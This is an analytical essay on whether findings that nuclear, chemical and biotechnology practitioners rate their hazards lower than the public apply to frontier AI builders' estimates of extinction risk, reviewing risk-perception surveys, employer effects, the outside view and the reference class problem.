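# Do Risk-Perception Findings from Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Work Apply to the Builders of Frontier AI?

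## The question and the terms it needs

People who work with a hazardous technology tend to rate its dangers lower than the public does. Most surveys since the 1980s have found this, and nuclear power is the standard example. Slovic (2012) wrote in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the general public does.

In September 2026 senior staff at an AI company did the opposite. After a colleague resigned over the danger of the technology, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that current models pose no such threat (International Business Times Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning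 AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). The fear concerns systems that the companies have not yet built, but they are still developing new ones. That same week OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

An outsider could read a figure like Hubinger's 10 per cent in three ways. If the pattern from the older fields holds at AI companies too, the figure comes from people inclined to play the danger down, and a better estimate is probably higher. If the companies attract people who were already frightened of AI, it may be too high. Or it may be about what a well-informed person ought to say, in which case any correction would make it worse.

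### Who relies on the builders' judgment

Much of the present oversight in the United States rests on AI builders' own perception of risk. Tom's Hardware reported in *Frontier AI employees alarmed* that the heads of the leading AI companies promised at a White House meeting in 2026 to "self-police". When a company polices itself, whether it holds a model back depends on how dangerous its own people think the model is, so any consistent error in their judgment directly affects the decision.

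Lawmakers have also started to ask for the employees' views. In November Mills (2026) reported, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, on the worries of more than two dozen sources. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly" from such employees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Such testimony is hard to check. Axios acknowledged in September that ignoring the insiders seems reckless because they see models that nobody outside has seen, but that nobody outside can validate their warnings. Evidence about how other professions judge their own hazards is attractive because using it requires no access to the models.

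Investors face the same problem with money at stake. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. One was that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology might advance faster than the means of keeping it safe. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but we can't tell from that sum whether the buyers believed the warning.

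Commentators also disagree on whether Anthropic overstates or understates the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the parts of the filing that he thought mattered and concluded, in his newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The critics whom Axios mentions think Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and bring on regulation that would suit them as incumbents. Either way, a prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes. Companies commonly disclose a long list of risks when they go public, and lawyers have reasons to lengthen the list that are unrelated to how worried the engineers are.

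These judgments mostly reach the public as bare percentages. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A reader who mistakes the number for a measured failure rate, like that of an aircraft part, will think it much firmer than the speaker may have meant.

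### Perceived risk, risk acceptance and perceived control

Calling the people who run a technology "too relaxed" about it can mean three different things, and most of the confusion in the AI debate comes from mixing them up.

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be. Researchers measure it with a rating scale (for example, from 1, "not at all risky", to 7) or by asking for a probability. It is the main subject of risk-perception research, which *Perception of risk* (1987) describes as the study of the judgements people make when asked to "characterize and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies". The word "perceived" does not imply that the judgement is mistaken. A National Academies guide to risk controversies calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived, and argues that laypeople and experts are often solving different problems.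 For example, one may be counting expected deaths per year while the other is thinking about the worst that could happen.

A perceived risk also needs an object, meaning a particular harm, over a particular period, from a particular system. Hubinger's figure covers the death of all humans within ten years. According to Axios, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a wider outcome with no time limit. The two figures therefore don't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. Nor can anyone subtract a rating of 3 out of 7 for nuclear reactors from a 10 per cent chance of extinction, although both are perceived risks.

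Risk acceptance is the willingness to go ahead at a given level of perceived risk. Besides the danger, it depends on factors such as trust in the managers of a technology and appreciation of its direct personal benefits, according to Slovic. People who perceive more risk usually take fewer risks. One questionnaire for construction workers splits perceived risk into probability, severity, and worry and insecurity, and workers who score higher on these tend to take fewer risks, according to *Exploring the acceptance of virtual reality training systems among construction workers*. There can still be many exceptions, and one would look for them among people in dangerous jobs.

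Perceived control is how far a person believes that they or their organisation can keep a hazard in check. Psychologists often define it more broadly, as the extent to which someone believes that they can predict or influence events, as in *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior*. People rate a hazard as riskier when they feel unable to control it. *Evaluating Determinants of Environmental Risk Perception for Risk Management in Contaminated Sites* gives nuclear power plants and flying as examples. People are also more willing to take a risk that they think they can control, according to *Biosafety*, a review of safety in biological laboratories. However, someone who feels in control does not necessarily think the risk is low.

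A test pilot shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose she is about to take up a new aircraft, and suppose (the figures are invented) that she expects a serious malfunction on 1 flight in 20. She trusts herself and her ground crew to deal with nine malfunctions in ten. Her chance of losing the aircraft is then

1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200 per flight.

The pilot's perceived control is high, since she expects to rescue nearly every bad situation. Her perceived risk is also high. At a 1 in 200 chance of loss per flight, the chance of at least one loss in a hundred flights is 1 − (199/200)^100, or about 39 per cent, far more than airline passengers would accept. Her risk acceptance is high too, because she flies anyway. An onlooker who saw her take off and concluded that she thinks the flight is safe would be wrong.

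Amodei looks something like this pilot. He gave that 25 per cent, and he is going ahead. When Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems "will remain under human control", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A promise to investors does not measure what he believes, but it does imply that he thinks control is achievable. Hubinger's perceived control is much lower. He said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to get one. Both men differ from the pilot in that she mostly risks her own life, whereas a person who accepts a chance of human extinction accepts it on behalf of everyone else.

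Separating the three terms resolves some of the September puzzle. The finding about nuclear experts concerns perceived risk. Continuing to build AI is a matter of risk acceptance, and a person can have reasons for it that hold at almost any level of perceived risk. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave two such reasons why the companies keep going: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The high rating itself is still puzzling, because the older surveys suggest that these people would give a low one.

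The distinction also matters for anyone who wants to correct the builders. If their perceived risk is wrong, an outsider can correct the estimate. If their perceived control is wrong, the useful response is to test the safeguards. If the disagreement is about risk acceptance, there may be no error to correct, and the dispute is over who has the right to run the risk.

### Who the builders are

A practitioner is someone whose job is to design, operate or research a hazardous technology, as opposed to a member of the public or an outside risk analyst. Reactor operators and virologists who work with live pathogens are practitioners. A frontier AI builder is an employee of a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

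Most frontier AI builders are easy to recognise as practitioners, but the two terms cover different groups. A university scientist who studies language models is a practitioner but not a frontier AI builder, while a recruiter at OpenAI is, under a literal reading of the definition, a frontier AI builder but not a practitioner. This limits what we can infer from a count of employees. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026), though Nolan puts the number above 1,300. The total alone does not establish how many of them have ever trained a model.

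Press reports also tend to run four groups together under labels such as "insiders" or "AI researchers".

Model developers design and train the systems. They are the nearest equivalent of the engineers who design reactors. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September argument, was a developer who worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

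Safety researchers, such as Hubinger and Marks, study how the systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. They work for the same companies as the developers and see many of the same models, but their job is to look for danger, so a nuclear firm's accident analysts would be a fairer comparison for them than its designers. Using their probability estimates to represent the developers' views assumes that the two groups agree.

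Executives, such as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman, decide what to train and when to release it. They answer to investors and speak in public with that in mind. Employees disagree about whether executives worry more or less than their staff. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Tom's Hardware, employees of both companies have told reporters that executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are. Both claims could be true if by "senior" Marks mainly meant experienced researchers, but both are impressions that people have of their colleagues.

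AI researchers outside the companies work in universities, non-profit organisations and smaller firms. Their estimates of the risk vary too widely to serve as a neutral baseline. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* collects several from people who work on AI safety. Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, puts the chance of a catastrophe or extinction over the next several decades at 15 per cent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction over the next century at 99.9 per cent unless humanity changes course. These people chose to work on the danger, so they can't represent the wider field either. Some people also move between groups. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, left, and in September 2026 joined the company's board and its safety committee.

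### What a reference class would license

A reference class is a group of past cases used to predict or correct a judgment about a new case. If a kitchen fitter quotes four weeks for a job, but his last thirty jobs took on average 50% longer than he quoted, his customer should plan for six weeks, even though he knows far more about kitchens than she does. She can make this correction because she has both the quote and the actual time for each past job.

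The proposed reference class for frontier AI builders is practitioners in nuclear, chemical and biological work. Placing the builders in that class would support the prediction that they rate AI's dangers lower than the public does. It would not yet justify correcting their ratings, because the surveys only compare practitioners' ratings with the public's. Showing that practitioners' ratings are too low requires evidence that the public's were nearer the truth. If practitioners generally understated hazards by half, a builder's estimate of 10 per cent should become 20, but if they were right, the 10 per cent should stand and the public's figure should be adjusted. Slovic warns against assuming that experts differ from laypeople simply because they know more. He also notes that radiation experts rate medical X-rays and radon gas as more dangerous than people generally believe, so even in the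 standard case the direction of the gap depends on the hazard.

Before any of that comes the question of whether frontier AI builders belong in the class at all. People who doubt it point to four differences:

- Many builders went to work on AI because they were worried about it.
- The worst hazards of AI are predicted ones, which people infer from theory, from models or from weaker precursors, and which have not themselves occurred.
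- AI has little accident history from which builders could learn, or to which they could grow accustomed.
- The companies describe safety as their mission, as Anthropic's founders did when they told prospective shareholders that they had started the firm in large part to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

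## How nuclear, chemical and biotechnology practitioners rate their own hazards

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers ask specialists and a sample of the public how risky each hazard on a list is, then compare the two groups' answers. The "experts" in these studies can be toxicologists, physicians, physicists or risk analysts, and only some of them work with the technology they are rating.

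### Nuclear power and radiation

In Sweden, Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg compared 137 nuclear experts with 1,099 members of the public. About 65 per cent of the public rated the risk above "very small", but very few of the experts did. Two people who both tick "very small" may have different probabilities in mind, so this result is better evidence of which group rated the risk higher than of how large the difference was.

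A study in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, found that villagers were the most averse to the risk, followed by physicians and then research scientists, according to the summary by Krewski, Turner and colleagues (2012) in *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada*. The physicians fell between the other two groups even though they were well educated and had no part in the tests.

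Slovic describes a reversal in which radiation experts worry more than the public about X-rays and about radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. A general habit of playing risks down would not explain this, but better knowledge of doses might, because most people receive far more radiation from radon and medical imaging than from power stations. However, specialists whose living depends on nuclear power also have nothing to lose by worrying about radon, so the reversal doesn't settle whether the experts are well informed or biased.

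Scientists also disagree with each other about nuclear risk. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental management, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. These groups have similar amounts of education, so schooling probably doesn't explain the differences. The reported differences are statistically significant, but a survey this large can detect fairly small ones. With two groups of 500, a gap of about six percentage points would be significant.

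### Chemicals

Toxicologists study how substances harm living things. They are practitioners, but they resemble a chemical company's safety staff more than the chemists who invent its products, so one might expect them to worry more about chemicals than the public does.

Toxicologists were much less worried about chemicals than the public was. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic put the same questions to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. (Nancy Neil published the full version in 1992 under the name Kraus.) The two groups disagreed most about dose. Toxicologists work on the principle that any substance can do harm in a large enough amount and a trace of a dangerous one may do very little, while the public tended to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter of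 a national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Thirty per cent of the public would not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. Among the roughly 250 million Americans of the time, that risk comes to about 25 cancers over a lifetime.

The public was wrong on the carcinogen question, so part of the gap between toxicologists' and laypeople's ratings comes from laypeople overrating small exposures. Moving the toxicologists' ratings towards the public's would have made them less accurate.

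Many of the toxicologists doubted that animal studies, their main method of testing, could predict effects in people. Neil and colleagues concluded that public controversy over chemicals might stem as much from the limits of the science as from popular misconceptions.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the exercise in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. In March 1993 they mailed a questionnaire to all 490 members of the national toxicology society, and 150 replied. They compared these replies to 1,506 telephone interviews with members of the public from the year before. For 36 of the 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to answer "high risk", often by a wide margin.

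That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that people play down the hazards they work with, because the list also included stress, crime, street drugs, alcohol and motor vehicle accidents. With only two exceptions among the 38 items, the toxicologists must have given fewer high ratings to most of these too. Working with chemicals would not readily explain less concern about crime, so something else about the toxicologists, such as their sex, income or general outlook, probably accounts for part of the difference.

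The Canadian toxicologists perceived risks as low but were not very willing to accept them. Most (82.6 per cent) agreed that chemicals had improved our health more than they had harmed it, but 61.3 per cent rejected the idea that Canadians should accept some health risks to strengthen the economy, and a large majority opposed lighter regulation. Only 43.4 per cent thought experts could accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment.

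Toxicologists in the Canadian survey also read the results of four animal studies of bromoethane, an industrial chemical that the questionnaire called "Chemical B", and rated how strongly each study suggested that it caused cancer. Only eight respondents agreed with the official US review panel on all four. Toxicologists who saw stronger evidence of cancer also tended to see a high risk to society from nuclear power plants. A person's view of reactors has no bearing on tumours in rats, so general attitudes seem to have influenced some technical judgments. The effect was modest. Four factors together, including the view of nuclear power and the respondent's sex, accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in how respondents read the studies (a correlation of 0.40).

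For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a similar questionnaire to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312 back. The survey shows how much practitioners vary between countries, but it cannot show an expert–public gap because it had no British public sample. British toxicologists rated most hazards lower than their Canadian and European colleagues did, but they were far more worried about asbestos. The share who called it a moderate or high risk was at least 25 percentage points larger than in either of the other groups, and half called it a high risk. Evidently they could give a high rating to a hazard within their field when they thought the evidence supported it.

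Krewski and colleagues surveyed Canadian specialists again in 2004, this time 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists, and compared their ratings with those from a public survey the same year. On a scale from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk"), the public's average across 30 hazards was 3.02 and the experts' was 2.68. The gap of 0.34 is about 0.8 of a standard deviation of the public's ratings, which is large for a survey difference. The two groups ranked the hazards similarly (rank correlation 0.74), and the experts rated smoking, obesity, physical inactivity, poverty and natural health products higher than the public did.

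The differences between the two professions are more informative than the average. Each profession mostly gave lower ratings to the hazards closest to its own work. Physicians gave lower ratings than toxicologists to vaccines (1.27 against 1.51), medical X-rays (1.66 against 1.95), blood transfusions, breast implants and waiting lists for health care. Toxicologists gave lower ratings to pesticides (2.14 against 2.58) and genetically modified food (1.41 against 1.79). Differences over stress and genetic makeup don't fit this pattern, and the samples were small. The researchers invited doctors through 1,500 newsletters of the Canadian Medical Association, and only about 5 per cent replied. Still, this comparison avoids the main problem with the public samples, because both groups were highly educated and answered the same questionnaire in the same year.

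### Biotechnology

Fewer researchers have compared specialists with the public on biotechnology, but their results are similar. In *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology* (2004), Savadori, Savio and colleagues found that the public rated every application in the study as riskier than experts did. Much like the Canadians, the two groups still agreed on the order of the risks, rating food applications as riskier than medical ones.

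In the same study, Savadori and colleagues found that experts' risk ratings for food applications depended on how harmful and how beneficial they thought the application was, while the public's also depended on familiarity and knowledge of science. For medical applications, perceived benefits helped to predict the experts' ratings but not the public's. People who work on a technology usually think it useful. If their view of the benefits affects their view of the danger, they will rate the danger lower even when they know no more about it than the public does. The effect could also run the other way, with low perceived danger making the technology seem more useful, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

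In *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts*, Sjöberg (2004) surveyed 469 members of the Swedish public and 49 experts. The public rated genetically modified food the worst of 18 technologies. The experts were much more positive about gene technology throughout, although, like the public, they did not think modified food was irreplaceable. Forty-nine experts is a small sample for judging a profession, but the difference is in the same direction as in the other study.

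*Scientists' and the Public's Views of Synthetic Biology* (Howell, Scheufele and colleagues, 2020) combined a survey of researchers in synthetic biology, the design of new or altered organisms, with a nationally representative survey of US adults. The two groups differed greatly in religion and ideology, and religion and politics were related to views of synthetic biology in different ways in each group. A researcher who is less worried than a member of the public about altering organisms may therefore differ from that person in religion as much as in expertise. Biologists also disagree among themselves, as in their long dispute over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

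### How firm the expert–public gap is

The best-known criticism of this literature, Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001), predates several of these studies. Rowe and Wright reviewed the nine empirical studies that then existed and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately. They argued that the early studies had weak methods and that social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the later ones.

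Some early samples were tiny. According to Sjöberg, the claim that experts judge risk objectively, uninfluenced by the dread and novelty that affect the public, rested on 12 risk analysts. They rated hazards ranging from nuclear power plants to mountain climbing, and nobody is an expert on all of them.

Confounding is the more serious problem with comparing specialists to the public. Women usually give higher risk ratings than men, and Neil and colleagues found that in the United States, men and better-educated members of the public were somewhat less concerned about chemicals. Specialist groups include many men and graduates, so a survey can find a gap between toxicologists and the public even if toxicology itself has no effect on opinions.

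The higher proportion of men among toxicologists could explain a small gap between their ratings and the public's, but not most of a large one. In the 1993 Canadian survey, 76.7 per cent of the toxicologists were men, compared with roughly half of the general population. If women were, hypothetically, 20 points more likely than men to rate a hazard as high, moving from a group that is half men to one that is three-quarters men would lower the share of high ratings by about 5 points. The 2004 survey supports this reading, since male and female experts did not differ significantly in their ratings and the gap with the public was still there.

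Education is harder to separate out because there is no group of toxicologists without degrees, so the natural check is to look at graduates outside the field. Neil and colleagues found that college-educated members of the public answered only slightly more like toxicologists than the rest of the public did. The disagreements among Barke and Jenkins-Smith's scientists, and between the Canadian physicians and toxicologists, also suggest that a person's field matters beyond their years of education.

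What people know about a hazard explains little of how risky they consider it. Across individuals, the correlation between the two is only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. In the 2004 Canadian results, Krewski and colleagues asked experts and the public about five hazards, including mobile phones and climate change. Both groups claimed about the same amount of knowledge, but the experts saw less risk from phones (1.97 against 2.51) and from climate change (2.41 against 2.77). Claimed knowledge can differ from real knowledge, and specialists may be more aware of what they don't know. Still, if the gap came mainly from experts knowing more, one would expect some difference in how much each group thought it knew.

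Some comparisons found no notable difference between experts and non-experts, including a study of hazardous events in the North Sea oil and gas industry summarised by Krewski and colleagues. The study suggested that such differences may be more prominent for extreme hazards. That would fit nuclear power, but it is a guess made after the fact to reconcile conflicting results.

Rowe and Wright's other criticism, about accuracy, has held up better. Researchers have rarely tested accuracy, which requires hazards with known death rates. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier attempt, in which 15 experts of various kinds estimated annual deaths more accurately than convenience samples of laypeople did. Their own study compared insurance underwriters, whose job is to price the risk of death, with university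 students. Both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood, and Wright and colleagues questioned the assumption that professional risk assessors are better at judging magnitudes. Underwriters deal with common causes of death, so the study is a poor guide to how well anyone judges a rare disaster.

Surveys published since Rowe and Wright's review have weakened its claim that specialists and the public barely differ in how they rate risks. Savadori and colleagues, Sjöberg, and Krewski and colleagues all found the public more worried than specialists on the whole. Researchers have reported gaps in other fields too, including nanotechnology. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from being a practitioner, and which group is closer to the truth.

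### Differences between employers

Comparing people within one profession avoids much of this trouble. Toxicologists in companies, universities and government agencies have similar training, and within each survey they answered the same questions in the same format. All three toxicology surveys asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share who agreed. The American and Canadian figures come from the Canadian report, and the British figures come from the British report.

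| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry came last in all three surveys. It trailed universities by 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian and British gaps are not reliable by themselves. The Canadian groups had between 37 and 60 members, and even with 60 in each, sampling error would be about 18 points either way. In Britain it was about 13. The agreement among the surveys is stronger evidence, because industry would come last in all three about once in 27 tries if employers made no difference.

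The British survey also includes direct ratings of perceived risk, which are more relevant here than opinions about animal tests. Academics gave the highest ratings for most of the 29 hazards. The share of academics who rated the risk as moderate or high was over 15 percentage points higher than the share of industry toxicologists for nuclear reactors, prescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace and three other hazards. Industry toxicologists did not exceed any other group by that much on any hazard.

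Barke and Jenkins-Smith found a similar pattern regardless of scientists' disciplines. Scientists in universities and in state and local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories did. British government toxicologists were also markedly less likely than academics to rate reactors and nuclear waste as high or moderate risks, although their views on some other hazards were closer to those of academics. In 1994 the British state still owned most of the country's nuclear industry, and the US federal government had taken on the disposal of nuclear waste. An employer's responsibility for the hazard may matter more than its commercial interest, though neither survey tested this.

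Sex can explain only a small part of the gap in ratings between academic and industry respondents. In Britain, women were 38.1 per cent of the academic respondents and 22.9 per cent of those in industry. For that 15-point difference in make-up to produce the 15-point gap in ratings, women would have to be almost 100 percentage points more likely than men to give a high or moderate rating.

The work itself is a more likely explanation for the employer effects. In Canada, academic toxicologists did more research and had less experience with risk assessment, while industry toxicologists did more product testing and worked more with humans. People who assess finished products may have good reasons to find them less alarming. Slovic and colleagues considered the employer effects reliable in both countries but warned that they could not determine the causes.

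Industry toxicologists were about as confident in animal testing in general as other toxicologists, but their confidence fell more when a study found cancer, which counts against a purely innocent explanation. In Canada, 68.2 per cent of them agreed that animals' reactions reliably predict human ones, about the same as government toxicologists (68.4 per cent) and academics (71.7 per cent). When the question specified that the study had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 in the other two groups. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry and 15 in government, and rose slightly among academics. There is a respectable scientific argument for giving such findings less weight, since 85.5 per cent of all the British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overstate the danger because some cancers appear only at high doses. But agreement fell most among the toxicologists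 whose employers had most to lose from a positive result.

The expert–public gap is larger than the employer gap, and researchers have found it for more technologies. But the employer gap is better supported as a finding about practitioners, because it holds between people with the same profession and similar schooling, and differences in sex explain little of it. The evidence for it comes from four surveys by two groups of researchers. Each survey questioned people only once, so the surveys can't show whether employers make their scientists calmer or hire calmer ones.

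## When a finding about one profession can be applied to another

To predict what people at an AI company believe from the older surveys, it helps to know whether chemical companies hire toxicologists who are already calm about risk or whether working there makes them calm. An AI company could recruit quite differently from a chemical company and still give its staff the same reasons to hope that the product succeeds, so the surveys are a better guide if the work itself makes toxicologists calm.

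Transfer means applying a finding about one group to another. People can transfer the size of an effect ("practitioners state half the true odds"), its direction ("practitioners state odds that are too low") or its cause ("people worry less about a product that pays their salary"). Transferring the size is the hardest to defend, but it is necessary for putting a corrected number on AI risk.

### The argument for raising the builders' estimates

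The argument for correcting frontier AI builders upwards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Practitioners in hazardous fields rate their hazards lower than outsiders do.
2. Part of that gap is error or bias, not better knowledge.
3. What causes that part is also present in AI companies.
4. So outsiders should raise the builders' estimates of AI risk.

Premise 1 is reasonably well supported. Surveys on nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology have mostly found the gap, with exceptions such as radon and X-rays. There is much less evidence for the rest of the argument. Reiss (2017) describes reasoning of this kind as two separate inferences, one about the group that researchers studied and another about the group they care about. Premises 1 and 2 are about nuclear engineers and toxicologists, and premise 3 extends the argument to AI, so someone could accept all the older survey findings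 and still reject premise 3.

The best objection to premise 2 is that the practitioners may be right. Suppose the true chance of a certain accident is 1 in a million per year, engineers say 1 in a million, and the public says 1 in a thousand. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the engineers have made no error. Toxicologists and the public disagreed in a similar way about small exposures to carcinogens, and the public was mistaken. Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople, but that doesn't support premise 2, because it isn't evidence that experts judge them less accurately.

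The employer gap gives premise 2 some support. Toxicologists with similar training answered differently depending on who employed them, so knowledge alone probably doesn't explain their answers. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether the industry toxicologists were too calm or the academics too worried.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give invalid probabilities where "learnability" is low, meaning that they have little background data or rarely find out whether they were right. Both reactor meltdowns and human extinction fit that description. This is a reason to expect poor estimates of both risks, but not to expect underestimates in particular.

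The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Something in AI companies may push builders' estimates down, as premise 3 claims, while something else pushes them up by more. To reach the conclusion, we would have to add that no upward influence is as strong as the downward one. Findings from the older fields can't establish this, because an influence peculiar to AI companies would not show up in a survey of toxicologists.

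### The outside view and the choice of a reference class

Research on forecasting provides the main reason to consult other professions, even though AI builders know their own systems far better. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is evidence about how similar cases turned out. In forecasting a new novel's sales, the plot and author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is now usually called taking the outside view.

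Kahneman illustrates this in *Beware the ‘inside view’* with a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately estimated that they would finish a draft in one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. Fox answered that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate, but hadn't connected it with their project. The curriculum took another eight years.

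Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. He claims only that the outside view tells you roughly where the answer lies, provided that you choose the reference class properly.

Fox's mistake is a reason to worry about frontier AI builders. Kahneman and Tversky thought that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, could hide the relevance of other cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) similarly argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so make forecasts that are too optimistic. They argue that this habit also makes people too cautious about single gambles, because people forget that risks partly cancel out over many decisions. A company can average its losses over a hundred products, but nobody can average out an extinction, so here the caution would be justified.

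Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a correction procedure. An analyst picks a reference class, finds the average outcome in that class, asks the expert for an estimate, works out how well such estimates predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the average accordingly. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher can correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 per cent of the time. That gives an accuracy index of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The corrected forecast is

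4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The authors warned that nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically.

The procedure can't be applied directly to AI, because there is no class of technologies that could have wiped out humanity with a known rate of doing so. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000, but they noticed that a change of units can sometimes help. Product development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets is easier to compare because it reflects how realistic planners are.

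The argument about AI builders relies on how far practitioners' estimates tend to be from the truth, rather than on how often technologies cause extinction. This is sensible, but measuring that error requires a known outcome, such as a project's final cost to compare with its budget. The expert–public surveys instead compare experts' estimates with the public's.

That leaves the problem of which class to use. The reference class problem, as the philosopher Alan Hájek defines it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, is that we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class, but Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations. These include subjectivism, which defines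 a probability as a person's degree of belief. An outsider therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that the builder's 10 per cent was only a personal opinion.

Take a safety researcher at an AI company who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. She belongs to at least these classes:

- Employees of companies that sell a hazardous product. If industry toxicologists are a guide, her estimate may be too low.
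- People whose job is to look for danger. They may notice dangers that others miss, or exaggerate the ones they find.
- People who have predicted the end of the world. Every such prediction with a date that has passed was wrong, so her estimate may be far too high. (Nobody would be around to record a correct one, which makes this a biased record.)
- Experts who rarely learn whether they were right. Her estimate may be well off in either direction.

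Kahneman and Tversky point out a trade-off in choosing a reference class. A broad class has plenty of cases, but they may have little to do with the one in question. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but may leave too few. For example, there are no cases in the class of safety researchers at frontier AI companies who predicted extinction and have since found out whether they were right.

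People who make many predictions can deal with the reference class problem better. A car insurer with a million customers can classify drivers by age, postcode or type of car and see which classification best predicts claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. That limit would apply to an estimate of the chance of human extinction, which is an individual case.

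### Transfer by cause

A better way to group professions is to ask what caused the effect. If nuclear engineers underestimate the risk of accidents because of something in how they work, and AI builders work the same way, we have grounds for grouping them together.

The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a version of this idea in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), mainly for biology and social science. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that Steel rejects assuming a finding carries over unless we know of a reason it shouldn't. That assumption would make a finding easier to apply the less we knew about the two groups, which can't be right.

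Checking first that the causes are the same in both groups is circular, because someone who knew all the causes in the second group would have no need to study the first. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. His solution is comparative process tracing, which means working out the chain of causes in the group you can study, then comparing the two groups only at the steps where they are likely to differ.

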